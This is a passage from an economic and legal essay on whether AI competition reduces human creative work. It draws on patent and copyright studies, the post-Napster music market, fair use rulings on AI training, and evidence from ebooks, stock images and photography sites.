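Patent law offers a closer test of whether strengthening an existing right leads to more work. Until 1988 a Japanese patent could in practice protect only one narrow claim, so a company had to file several patents to cover different versions of an invention. A reform then allowed many claims in one patent, and practitioners told Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter that it had broadened protection considerably. In *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?* (2001), Sakakibara and Branstetter followed 307 Japanese firms and found no increase in research spending or inventions that they could plausibly attribute to the reform. The reform applied to every firm at once, so they had no unaffected Japanese firms for comparison. Many of the firms also sold abroad and already had foreign patents, which would have weakened the effect of a change at home.

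Having patents at all may affect what people invent more than how much they invent. Biasi and Moser summarise a 2005 study in which Moser counted exhibits at nineteenth-century world fairs. Countries with patent laws did not produce more innovations than those without. But inventors in countries without patents concentrated on industries such as scientific instruments and food processing, where they could protect inventions through secrecy. Few countries lacked patents at the time, and exhibits are an imperfect measure of invention. The result is still consistent with Plant's view that patents draw talent from one kind of work to another.

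Other studies examine what happens when owners lose control of existing inventions. During the First World War, the Trading with the Enemy Act let American firms use German-owned patents without the owners' consent. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Alessandra Voena used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare narrow fields in which firms received licences under the Act with fields in which they did not. American inventors patented about 20 percent more in the licensed fields. Wartime demand for chemicals may account for some of the difference, if it was strongest in the fields that firms chose to license.

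Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser later examined German patents and found that German chemists invented 28 percent more in the fields that the American government had licensed, despite losing their American rights. Competition from the new American producers may have pushed German firms to invest. But this was a single seizure by a wartime enemy, and firms that expected regular compulsory licences might behave differently.

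Research on human genes has given two answers. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing the genome. The public project released its data freely, while Celera sold access to the genes it sequenced first and barred customers by contract from passing the data on. Celera's advantage ended within about two years, when the public project sequenced the same genes. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared these genes with those that had been public from the start, and found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes. The public project may have reached the more promising genes first, so Williams also followed the same genes before and after their data became public.

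Gene patents, by contrast, had no effect on follow-on research or product development, according to Biasi and Moser's account of a study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams. The study linked the genes named in American patent applications to later research and products. Patented genes had attracted more research even before they were patented, so comparing them directly with other genes would mislead. Sampat and Williams instead used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so getting a patent is partly a matter of luck.

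A likely reason for the difference is that a patent makes the information public, while Celera's contracts kept it from spreading. The effect of patents also depends on the kind of product. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that when a court strikes down a patent, later inventors cite it 50 percent more often. The increase came from computers, electronics and medical instruments. They did not find that patents blocked later invention in drugs or chemicals.

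Drugs are also where the length of protection seems to matter most for new work. A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug on patients, so a longer trial uses up more of the patent's 20 years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish et al., 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took three years. The one in patients whose cancer had not spread took 18, because it takes longer to see whether a treatment helps healthier patients live longer. If each patent began with its trial, the first company would have 17 years of protection left when the trial ended, and the second would have two.

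Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies run many more trials for late cancers than for early ones and very few for prevention. Publicly funded trials show the same pattern, but less strongly. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. Early cancers may be harder to treat, but companies do invest in early-stage blood cancers, where trials are shorter because regulators accept blood tests as early evidence that a drug works. The researchers cannot fully separate the effect of the patent term from that of impatient investors, who may avoid an 18-year project however long the patent lasts. Faster approval would help with both problems, while longer protection would help only with the patent term.

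### Recorded music after Napster

The closest precedent for a sudden fall in revenue from creative work came from a new technology, online file sharing. In 1999 Napster let people copy almost any recorded song without paying, and copyright in music became very hard to enforce. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (Waldfogel, 2017) reports that American revenue from recorded music then fell by more than half, after growing through most of the twentieth century. Early researchers disagreed about whether file sharing was responsible, and one well-known study found no significant effect on record sales. By 2017 most scholars accepted that unpaid copying had caused most of the fall.

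If the incentive to record music depended on revenue alone, new music should have dwindled. Instead the number of new songs released each year roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010. (The open database MusicBrainz shows an even longer climb, from about 50,000 new songs in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007, although volunteers compile it and may have recorded recent songs more fully.)

The additional songs could have been bad ones. In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), Waldfogel measured quality in three ways. One index combined a few dozen critics' lists of the best albums, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best of all time. It had been falling in the late 1990s and stayed flat after Napster. The other two measured the radio play and sales of each year's music, adjusting for the drop in listening as songs get older. If five-year-old songs were played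 more in 2008 than five-year-old songs were in 2004, the later songs count as better. Both indices rose after 1999, but they cover the newest music only in its first few years, so they can't show whether people will still listen to it decades later.

Output held up because costs fell along with revenue. By the industry's own estimate, a record company used to spend about $1 million to bring out an album by a new artist, including studio time, a video, radio promotion and shipping to shops. Digital tools let musicians record a passable song on a laptop and put it on iTunes for about $10. Once copying halved expected sales, a label might drop a $1 million album, but a musician recording at home could still go ahead.

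Cheap production also raised the number of good songs, because nobody can tell in advance which songs will succeed. Suppose labels can afford to release only the 100 most promising of 300 proposed songs. If their forecasts were perfect, the other 200 would all be less popular than any of the 100, and the public would gain little from hearing them. Since forecasts are poor, some of the 200 would have been hits. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the tripling of new music was worth about 20 times as much to listeners as it would have been under perfect forecasting. Independent labels, which mostly released artists the major labels had passed over, raised their share of top-selling albums from about 12 percent to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010.

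This result matters most to the case for a levy because it is the only one in which sales of a whole kind of creative work collapsed and the supply of new work still grew. A fall in revenue alone therefore does not show that people will create less.

The main weakness is that copying and cheap production arrived together worldwide, which leaves no comparison group. With cheap tools and enforceable copyright, musicians might have made even more songs, or better ones. The result also doesn't mean that musicians prospered. Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, found that the total earnings of creative workers were rising while average earnings fell. He could not tell how much of the fall came from a change in who was working. If 100 people who each earn $50,000 are joined by 100 beginners who each earn $2,000, the average drops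 to $26,000 even though nobody's earnings have fallen.

Part of the boom may also have been temporary. Waldfogel suggested to the American Economic Association that cheap publishing had released a backlog of books that writers could not publish before, and that Netflix and Amazon were overspending on films and shows as they competed for subscribers.

### How far AI resembles file sharing

AI tools reduce the cost of making creative work, as home recording did, and may reduce it further because they can also save some of the creator's time. A laptop replaced the studio, but songwriters still spent about as many hours writing. The effect on each kind of work depends on whether its cost falls as fast as its income.

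An illustrator who accepts only jobs that pay at least $40 an hour, for example, would need $1,600 for a book cover that takes 40 hours. The cover pays $2,000, so the illustrator takes the job. Competition from AI then cuts the fee to $800. If the illustrator can use AI to finish a cover in 15 hours, the minimum fee falls to $600 and the illustrator keeps making covers. If a cover still takes 30 hours, the minimum is $1,200 and the illustrator stops.

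File sharing on Napster let people copy only existing recordings, so they still relied on musicians for new songs. An AI model can supply new songs too. The number of songs could therefore triple again while fewer people write them, and Waldfogel's measure, which counts works, would show another golden age. Whether the public should mind is a matter for premise 4.

Musicians also had income that did not depend on record sales. In a survey of 5,000 American musicians that MacGarvie and Moser cite, the average respondent drew only 12 percent of their revenue from sources related to copyright. The industry also began selling streaming subscriptions, and Spotify grew from half a million paying subscribers in 2010 to 50 million in March 2017. A copywriter or illustrator who works on commission has no concert income to replace lost work, and AI competes for the commissions themselves.

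Music was also unusually cheap to make, even for creative work. Waldfogel notes that video still costs more to make than music or books because it usually takes more people. Digital cameras cut the price of equipment for small filmmakers by about 99 percent, but that hardly affects a $100 million production budget. Film revenue never collapsed as music revenue did, so nobody has observed what happens to expensive films when half their income disappears. The history of recorded music is weak evidence that such films would survive, or that a newspaper would keep paying reporters for a year-long investigation.

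### Some protection, more protection and costly work

The evidence supports premise 1 most clearly where creators previously had no protection. Italian composers wrote more and better operas once they had a basic copyright. Strengthening an existing right has had much weaker effects on new work, both in the Japanese reform and in the extension of opera copyright beyond the composer's life. The harm to readers and later researchers is easier to find than the benefits. The exception is work that takes a lot of money or time before it earns anything, such as a cancer drug that needs an 18-year trial. A few more years of protected income could decide whether a company starts such a project.

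A levy would add to the copyright protection that creators already have. If AI leaves most of their income in place, the payment resembles a longer term or a broader patent, and these studies give little reason to expect much new work from it. If AI takes nearly all of an occupation's income, its members are closer to the position of Italian composers before 1801, and a payment that rose with their output could lead to considerably more new work. None of the studies tested a payment from a fund, however. The Italian composers also lost money to people who copied their operas, whereas an illustrator may lose it to a competitor who has copied nothing that copyright protects.

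## Losing sales to copies and losing sales to competitors

Premise 2 is that income lost to AI competition weakens creation just as income lost to copying does. For a single creator this is nearly self-evident, since a $500 loss is the same size whatever caused it. But copiers and competitors affect the market in different ways. The novel in the earlier example costs $60,000 to write and $1 a copy to deliver, so with 10,000 readers it breaks even at $7. A pirate can sell the same text for a little over $1, so even the readers who love the book most can get it without paying the author.

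Suppose instead that nobody copies it, but a publisher uses AI to produce a different novel for $6,000. With 10,000 sales, that novel breaks even at $1.60 a copy. Readers who value the human novel at least $5.40 more than the AI novel will still pay $7 for it, and if there are 10,000 of them, its author can keep writing. Competition therefore drives out books that too few readers strongly prefer, while piracy can drive out any book.

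Competition can also prevent books that are worth writing, though. If only 4,000 readers prefer the human novel, it has to sell for $16 to cover the same $60,000. Some of them will not pay that much, so the book may go unwritten even if the 4,000 together value it at more than it would cost.

### Five ways to lose a reader

A food writer might sell a cookbook and run a website that earns money from advertisements. If someone posts the whole cookbook online and people read it there instead of buying it, the writer loses sales that copyright exists to protect. Changing a few words does not excuse the copier. There are exceptions, however. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* summarises a case about a company that published entire technical standards that had become part of the law. A federal appeals court held that the company would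 probably win on fair use.

An AI search tool may instead answer a question about the writer's lentil soup, so the reader never visits the website. Anyone may repeat the ingredients and the cooking time because they are facts, so a summary that gives only those can replace every visit without taking anything that copyright protects. The writer's story about learning the soup from a grandmother is expression, and a summary that follows it closely enough can infringe. In its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office was more doubtful about tools that fetch articles and return abridged versions than about tools that return links.

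A model may also write new recipes in the writer's dry, impatient voice. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) includes a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, using short, bare sentences to describe a woman and a boy crossing a bridge. The passage is not in the novel, and copyright does not cover style. Critics of this rule argue that style is often most of what buyers pay for. Its defenders say that a right in a style would be hard to define and could give one writer control over a large area of creative work.

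A cookbook writer may also lose sales to thousands of AI-written cookbooks that don't resemble hers. Some shoppers buy one of those, and others give up before they find her book. Liang and Lu note that Amazon limited how many books people could self-publish on Kindle each week after a surge of AI-generated titles. Each of these books is lawful if it copies nobody's expression, so a writer cannot sue over them. The market dilution argument is an attempt to hold the AI developer responsible for them because it copied protected works to build the model.

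Finally, a free app may plan meals so well that people stop buying cookbooks. No exclusive right covers this loss. Publishers of road atlases had no claim against the makers of satellite navigation either.

Some losses do not count against fair use even when there has been copying. According to Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the only market harm relevant to fair use is substitution, where people choose the new product instead of the old one. For example, a reviewer who quotes a cookbook and persuades everyone that its recipes don't work may destroy its sales, but the author has no claim.

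### Why patents stop independent inventors

The patent rule against independent inventors also rests on incentives. Suppose two laboratories each spend $12 million looking for the same drug. A lone seller would earn $20 million from it, while two competing sellers would earn $6 million each. If both laboratories could sell the drug, both would lose money, and a laboratory that expected a rival might never start. Under patent law, one laboratory gets the $20 million and the other cannot sell the drug, even if it finished only a week later without knowing about its rival.

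The rule is easier to defend for inventions than for books. Other firms can look up a patent's claims to see what they may not make, and an infringer who had read them could easily pretend to have thought of the invention independently. But the public gains nothing from the second laboratory's $12 million, and the rule can encourage firms to race when one research programme would have been enough.

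Patents are therefore a precedent, though a limited one, for paying people who lose sales to competitors. A patent covers only rivals who sell the invention described in its claims, so a firm that treats the same disease with a different molecule may take all of the patent owner's customers and owe nothing. A comparable right for a writer of detective stories would cover a particular story, even against someone who came up with it independently, but everyone would be free to write other detective stories.

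### The schoolchildren

American judges have had to decide whether such competition counts against fair use when the competitor is a model whose developer copied books to train it. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Copying with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which favours fair use under the first factor.

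In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training was highly transformative and was fair use. The authors had complained that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and said that copyright does not exist to prevent that kind of competition.

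Alsup held separately that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the company then settled the case for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The payment resulted from how Anthropic had obtained the books, so it doesn't measure what authors lost, or might lose, to Claude.

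Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided a similar case brought against Meta and called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt. A child who learns from books may grow up to write a few more, but one person with a model can produce any number of competing works in a tiny fraction of the time.

The arithmetic of the $60,000 novel supports this. A former schoolchild who writes a similar book also has living expenses while writing it, spends about $60,000, and cannot sell it for much less than $7. If a model cuts the cost of a similar novel to $6,000, the price can fall to $1.60. At a cost of $600, the price can fall to $1.06, almost as low as the pirate's. A publisher with such a model can also wait to see which kind of novel sells and then produce 50 of them, avoiding the expense of failures much as a pirate does. The freedom to imitate style did writers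 little harm while imitation cost about as much as original work. Cheap imitation removes that protection, which is the best argument for premise 2.

The imitations are still different books, so readers who prefer the original have a reason to pay for it that they wouldn't have if a pirate sold them the identical text. How many readers care is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between thrillers and memoirs.

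### Market dilution

Chhabria concluded that market dilution can count against fair use. Someone who buys a model's romance novel instead of a person's has substituted one for the other, even though the books share no sentences. He expected the effect to vary. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but cheap books may keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed or from selling enough to continue. Piracy, by contrast, does the most damage to authors who are already successful.

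Meta won anyway. The 13 authors had relied mainly on two other kinds of harm. They said that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but the models would not produce any meaningful portion of them. They also said that Meta's copying had cost them licence fees. Chhabria refused to count those fees, because the owner in every fair use case has lost the fee for the disputed use, so counting it would always settle the case in the owner's favour. The authors offered no meaningful evidence for the dilution argument, which might have succeeded.

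The ruling therefore provides little evidence about whether dilution is happening. Chhabria does address remedies, writing that when fair use fails, the developer will often be able to continue but will have to pay for a licence. He describes copyright's main concern as preserving the incentive for human beings to create, so his argument is close to the incentive argument for a levy. However, it applies only to developers who copy protected works without permission.

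The Copyright Office had reached a similar view a few weeks earlier, in a report that does not bind the courts. It warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data, though it admitted that the question was new. The Office did not give a single answer on whether training is fair use. It considers research that does not reproduce the works in its output likely to be fair use. But it thinks commercial training on vast collections to make content that competes with them goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the developer got the works illegally.

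Opponents of the dilution theory have focused on how far it would extend. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes a brief by the Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, warning that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A scholar might, for example, scan 500 romance novels to find out what their plots have in common, then publish a guide that helps thousands of people write romances. The guide would copy no one's prose, but it would lead to many competing novels, and a court that accepted dilution would have to count those novels as market harm or explain why it shouldn't.

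The law professor Matthew Sag raises another difficulty in the same litigation, in which authors and publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side, Sag (2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harms that fall on authors collectively. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 romance novels and its output then takes a fifth of the genre's sales. Each author has lost money, but if any one of them had kept a novel out of the training data, the model would have been just as good and that author's sales just as low. A court that compares the world with and without the copying of one plaintiff's book will therefore find no harm in any of the 100,000 cases, though it may find a great deal if it looks at all the copying together, as Chhabria proposed to do.

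Sag accepts that what he calls indirect expressive substitution may count in appropriate circumstances. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rightsholders, asked the judge not to follow either *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It argues that training is not transformative at all, and that a market in training licences already exists, which unlicensed copying can harm. Kang counted 55 outside groups and individuals, besides the Authors Alliance, that had filed briefs by late November 2026.

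### A competitor that copied along the way

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a more traditional kind of competition. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a court opinion. A startup called Ross Intelligence wanted to sell a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from opinions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from opinions, which are in the public domain.

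In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Two years earlier he had wanted a jury to decide on fair use. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, he now found that the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, while the other two factors favoured Ross. One of those two was the amount taken, which favoured Ross because none of the copied text reached the public. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says he was more concerned that Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and the possible sale of headnotes as training data.

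Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit heard the case on 11 June 2026. Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) reports that one judge said the parties were "worlds apart" on which market mattered. Ross argued that headnotes had no market of their own, and that it would be circular to count harm to a market in AI training that Thomson Reuters had itself created. Thomson Reuters said it had lost customers to Ross, the exclusive use of its content for its own AI, and possible licence fees.

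The appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, calls it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw used headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build another tool for the same purpose. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the copying "minimally transformative, at best" for this reason. Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free court opinions, but used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court also disagreed with Bibas about the amount taken. Ross had copied only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but each was a complete work, and Ross had needed none of them.

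The court found that Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw. The R Street Institute notes that the court also counted harm to the "rapidly developing" market for headnotes as training data. Chhabria rejected a similar argument as circular, but he was considering lost fees for a transformative use, and the Third Circuit had already decided that this use was hardly transformative.

So Thomson Reuters won a case about customers it had lost, or stood to lose, to Ross, a competitor whose product contained none of Thomson Reuters's writing. It won because of how Ross had built the product. If Ross had paid people to write all the questions from the court opinions, it could have taken the same customers and owed nothing. The money Thomson Reuters had for new headnotes would have fallen by the same amount.

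The decision may not carry over to chatbots, because the court stressed that Ross's system wrote nothing of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the court's reasoning in the pending cases almost immediately.

### Infringement as dependence

Under current law, courts consider whether a new work resembles an old one too closely. The economists Liang and Lu propose considering instead whether the new work depends on the old one. By their definition, an AI output infringes on an existing work if the model could not have generated the output without that work in its training data.

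The paper treats each work as a point in space and the AI model as a rule that turns a set of existing works into the set of works it can generate. Under this rule, the model can reproduce everything it was trained on, adding training works never shrinks the set it can generate, and training it on its own output never enlarges that set.

A simplified version has one dimension. Suppose five novels sit at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10 on a scale from cheerful to bleak, and the model can blend them to generate anything between 1 and 10. Without the novel at 10, the model could generate nothing above 6, so every output above 6 infringes on that novel. Likewise, every output below 3 infringes on the novel at 1. Removing any one of the middle three would not change what the model can generate. The permissible outputs therefore lie between 3 and 6, a third of the range.

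The results can differ sharply from those of copyright. An output at 7 infringes the novel at 10, even though the two may not be very similar. An output at 4 could be nearly identical to an existing novel and still be allowed, because the model could have reached it by blending the novels at 3 and 6.

New works change the answer only if they widen the range the model could reach without depending on any single author. If somebody writes a novel at 9, the model can reach 9 even without the bleakest book, so the permissible range expands to 3 through 9. A new novel at 5 would not change the range.

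Liang and Lu then consider what happens as the number of works becomes very large. If extreme works are exponentially rare, as very tall people are, each has others close to it, and almost everything the model can generate eventually becomes permissible. If the distribution has a heavy tail, as wealth does, the most unusual work may remain far from the next one however many people write, and some outputs may depend on a single author indefinitely.

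This test would do little for the authors whom dilution is likely to hurt most. Conventional romances resemble one another, so removing any one of them from the training data would hardly change the model. The test also removes only one work at a time. If two novelists had both written at 10, the model could produce something that bleak only if it had been trained on at least one of them, but neither could claim that their own work was necessary. Running the test on a large model would mean retraining it without each book in turn. The result would show who contributed something irreplaceable, which is a reason to pay them but not the reason given in premise 2.

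### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with one detective novelist who earns $40,000 a year. In the first three cases below, the novelist loses $10,000 of that income.

| What happens | Income lost | Copyright claim | Claim under Liang and Lu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells the novelist's latest book with the names changed | $10,000 | Yes | Not applicable unless extended to people; then usually yes |
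| A human admirer writes new mysteries in the same style | $10,000 | No | Not applicable unless extended to people; then possibly |
| A model trained only on licensed and public-domain works writes mysteries that readers buy instead | $10,000 | No | No, because the novelist's books were not in the training data |
| A model trained on the novelist's books is sold only for dating old manuscripts | $0 | Probably not, because of fair use | No, because the model writes nothing |

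Premise 2, taken literally, treats the first three cases alike, because a novelist who will not start another book for less than $35,000 a year stops writing in each of them. Few people would want the admirer to pay, however, since admirers like this one write most detective fiction. One reason to treat people and models differently is that a human imitator has to earn a living from the same readers and so can't undercut the novelist by much. That reason applies equally to the model trained on licensed works, which is as cheap to run as any other model. Yet no version of market dilution applies to that model, because its developer has copied nothing without permission and does not need fair use.

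A right to refuse training would not help the novelist much either. Suppose there are 5,000 detective novelists and a developer needs books from any 1,000 of them. The model will cost each of the 5,000 about $10,000 a year, whether or not it was trained on their books. The developer offers $300 a book. A novelist who refuses will still lose the $10,000 a year, because the developer can go to someone else, so each novelist is better off accepting. The developer pays $300,000 in total, and the novelists lose $50 million a year. They could demand more if they bargained together and all refused lower offers, though a developer that could use out-of-copyright books instead would not need theirs.

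The comparison assumes that a model trained on licensed works would write equally good mysteries. If its mysteries were worse and cost the novelist only $7,000, unlicensed copying would be responsible for the other $3,000 of the $10,000 loss. A court applying copyright would have reason to look only at that $3,000, but the novelist deciding whether to start another book has still lost the whole $10,000.

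## How far AI output has displaced human work

Premise 3 is that creators lose a substantial part of the income they would have earned without AI. People often confuse this lost income with three other quantities: the number of works people make, the quality of those works, and what buyers gain from AI output. Suppose 100 illustrators each sell 50 pictures a year at $200, and competition from AI halves the price. If they all keep drawing, together they lose $500,000 a year, their buyers save the same amount, and the public still gets 5,000 human-made pictures. If 30 of them quit, the public gets 1,500 fewer.

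An incentive argument for a levy holds only if AI reduces the number or quality of human works. A fall in creators' income isn't enough by itself. After Napster, income from recorded music fell, but the number and quality of new recordings did not.

### Books

The most detailed measurements come from Amazon's ebook shop. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared there each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran short previews of some 48,000 books through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs. It detected AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023 but in more than half of those from 2025.

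So far, books containing AI text have not replaced human ones. The number of books without detected AI text stayed about the same, and so did their readership, which Reimers and Waldfogel infer from the number of ratings each book receives. In eight narrow categories, such as fantasy and sports biography, they also followed authors who first published between 2010 and 2022. These authors released more books from 2024 on than before. Some of the extra books contain AI text, but *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a later, retitled revision of the paper, reports that the same authors' output without AI held steady.

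In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 to daily sales figures from one of the five largest publishers. They ran the full text of each novel through an AI-text detector. Novels with AI text in more than a quarter of their passages made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11 percent of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by spring 2026.

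Over the same period, the number of novels selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold, so revenue per novel fell. This comparison exaggerates the decline because the sample contains nothing published before 2023. Every book in it was new at the start, but by 2026 many were two or three years old and probably past their best sales. A fairer test counts only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On that measure, novels with no AI text still earned less per book in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. They earned 35 percent more in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI had arrived last and was least common.

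That pattern fits the idea that AI novels were taking sales from human ones, but does not prove it. Genres differ in many other ways, and revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading. A larger share of novelists in 2025 may also have been beginners, who pull down the average.

Revenue per book can fall without reducing an author's income. A novelist who used to earn $6,000 from each of four novels a year, and now earns $4,000 from each of six, still makes $24,000 a year.

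Both studies depend on the detector's accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. If authors rewrote AI drafts heavily enough to pass as human, the studies overstate how well human output has held up. Reimers and Waldfogel have a partial check on this, because the share of books they detected as AI-generated is close to what they would expect if all the growth since 2022 had come from AI.

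A larger limitation is that the increase is mostly in self-published books. Reimers and Waldfogel found no comparable jump in American copyright registrations for written works, which went from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024. A history written over six years on a publisher's advance belongs to a different market from a romance novel sold through a Kindle subscription. The market for such histories would also respond more slowly, because a book that appeared in 2025 may have been under contract since before ChatGPT. Any fall in their number might not show for several years.

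### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books added to consumer surplus. They used the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales and compared the surplus from all books released in a year with the surplus from only those without AI text. By this calculation, AI books raised readers' surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

Seven percent is small for a market in which releases tripled. Most AI books have hardly any readers, and they receive about 61 percent fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month. Readers gained from books ranked below the top 200 new titles in each category each month, because the additional releases raised the quality of the book at each of those ranks. The additional releases did not improve the top 200.

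The estimated gain to readers is fragile, ranging from 3.2 to 9.8 percent for 2025 depending on how readily they will swap one book for another. The gain is smallest if they swap easily. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel had projected an eventual gain of a quarter to a half. The calculation also assumes that no book containing AI text would exist without AI. Some authors would have written the same book more slowly, so the estimate overstates the gain to that extent.

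### Authors who use AI themselves

AI also lowers the cost of writing, and so the income an author needs to continue. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which an AI assistant cut the time people spent on writing tasks by roughly 40 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 385 author names that published more AI-heavy novels after their first, and 287 of them increased their monthly output. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies per novel, too few to repay an author who had spent months on each.

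Authors who published books both with and without AI text in 2023 received about 35 percent fewer ratings on the AI books, which suggests those books had fewer readers. The gap has since narrowed, apparently because the models improved.

In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, 45 percent used AI in their work and 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. More than three-quarters of those who did not use it thought it unethical. Authors who don't use AI face lower prices while their costs stay the same, so if AI does drive people out of writing, they are the most likely to leave first.

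### Stock images and illustration

The fall in human output is clearer for pictures. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, which advertisers and publishers buy ready-made, using the same kind of comparison as the study of Italian operas. After AI images arrived, the total number of pictures for sale rose sharply but the number made without AI fell dramatically, according to a summary by Stanford's business school. Buyers tended to choose the AI pictures. They gained because the images on sale became better and more varied, but photographers and illustrators lost out.

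Some human images may be missing because their creators switched to making AI images and stayed in business. A photographer who leaves one marketplace can also sell through another, or photograph weddings.

AI pictures can cost a photographer money even when no buyer prefers them. By May 2025, almost half the images on Adobe Stock were AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). It quotes photographer Robert Kneschke, who said new images could take two months or more to go on sale, compared with a few days previously. Adobe then limited how many images each contributor could upload.

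In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. They followed artists who were already active and did not adopt AI as a main tool. Illustrators posted significantly fewer works after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. A general decline in the site's popularity would presumably have affected both groups. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and artists who lose viewers' attention may lose commissions too.

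There is less evidence on illustrators' earnings. CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* cites a Society of Authors survey from early 2024 in which 26 percent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI and 37 percent said their income had fallen. CEPIC is a trade body for picture agencies, and illustrators who had lost work had the most reason to answer the survey. Even so, pictures are the market with the best evidence for all the steps from AI competition to fewer human works.

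### Photographers who held back

Creators might also respond to the training itself, whether or not AI takes their customers. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested this on Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use most of their pictures for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released a set of 25,000 nature images for training commercial AI. It did not pay the photographers, who could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

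Unsplash chose the images with a database query that stopped at 25,000, in no deliberate order, so many similar pictures were left out more or less by accident. Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one picture in the set to 3,754 whose pictures had qualified but were left out. After the release, the contributors in the set uploaded about 1.1 fewer pictures a month relative to the others, a drop of roughly 38 percent, and were slightly more likely to close their accounts.

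The pattern of the decline suggests that contributors were reacting to the release. Contributors with one picture in the set cut their uploads by 22 percent, and those with several cut theirs by 45 percent. Contributors who advertised themselves as available for hire cut theirs by more than the others did. The overall drop grew from 34 percent to 49 percent after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion made it possible to generate images on ordinary computers.

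The result is harder to interpret because contributors in the set had been uploading more than twice as many pictures a month as the comparison group. If two photographers lose interest and halve their uploads, one from four pictures a month to two and the other from two to one, the first drops by one picture more without any reaction to AI. Peukert and colleagues report broadly similar results from a model of proportional changes, although that model is sensitive to the most prolific users. Uploads had also been steady in both groups for 18 months and then diverged at once, which a gradual loss of interest would not explain.

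Peukert and colleagues found no matching fall in Instagram posts among about 1,100 contributors who also used Instagram, so these photographers seem to have kept taking photographs but withheld some from Unsplash. They lost no sales by doing so, since Unsplash had never paid for pictures, whereas a novelist who withholds a book loses whatever it would have earned.

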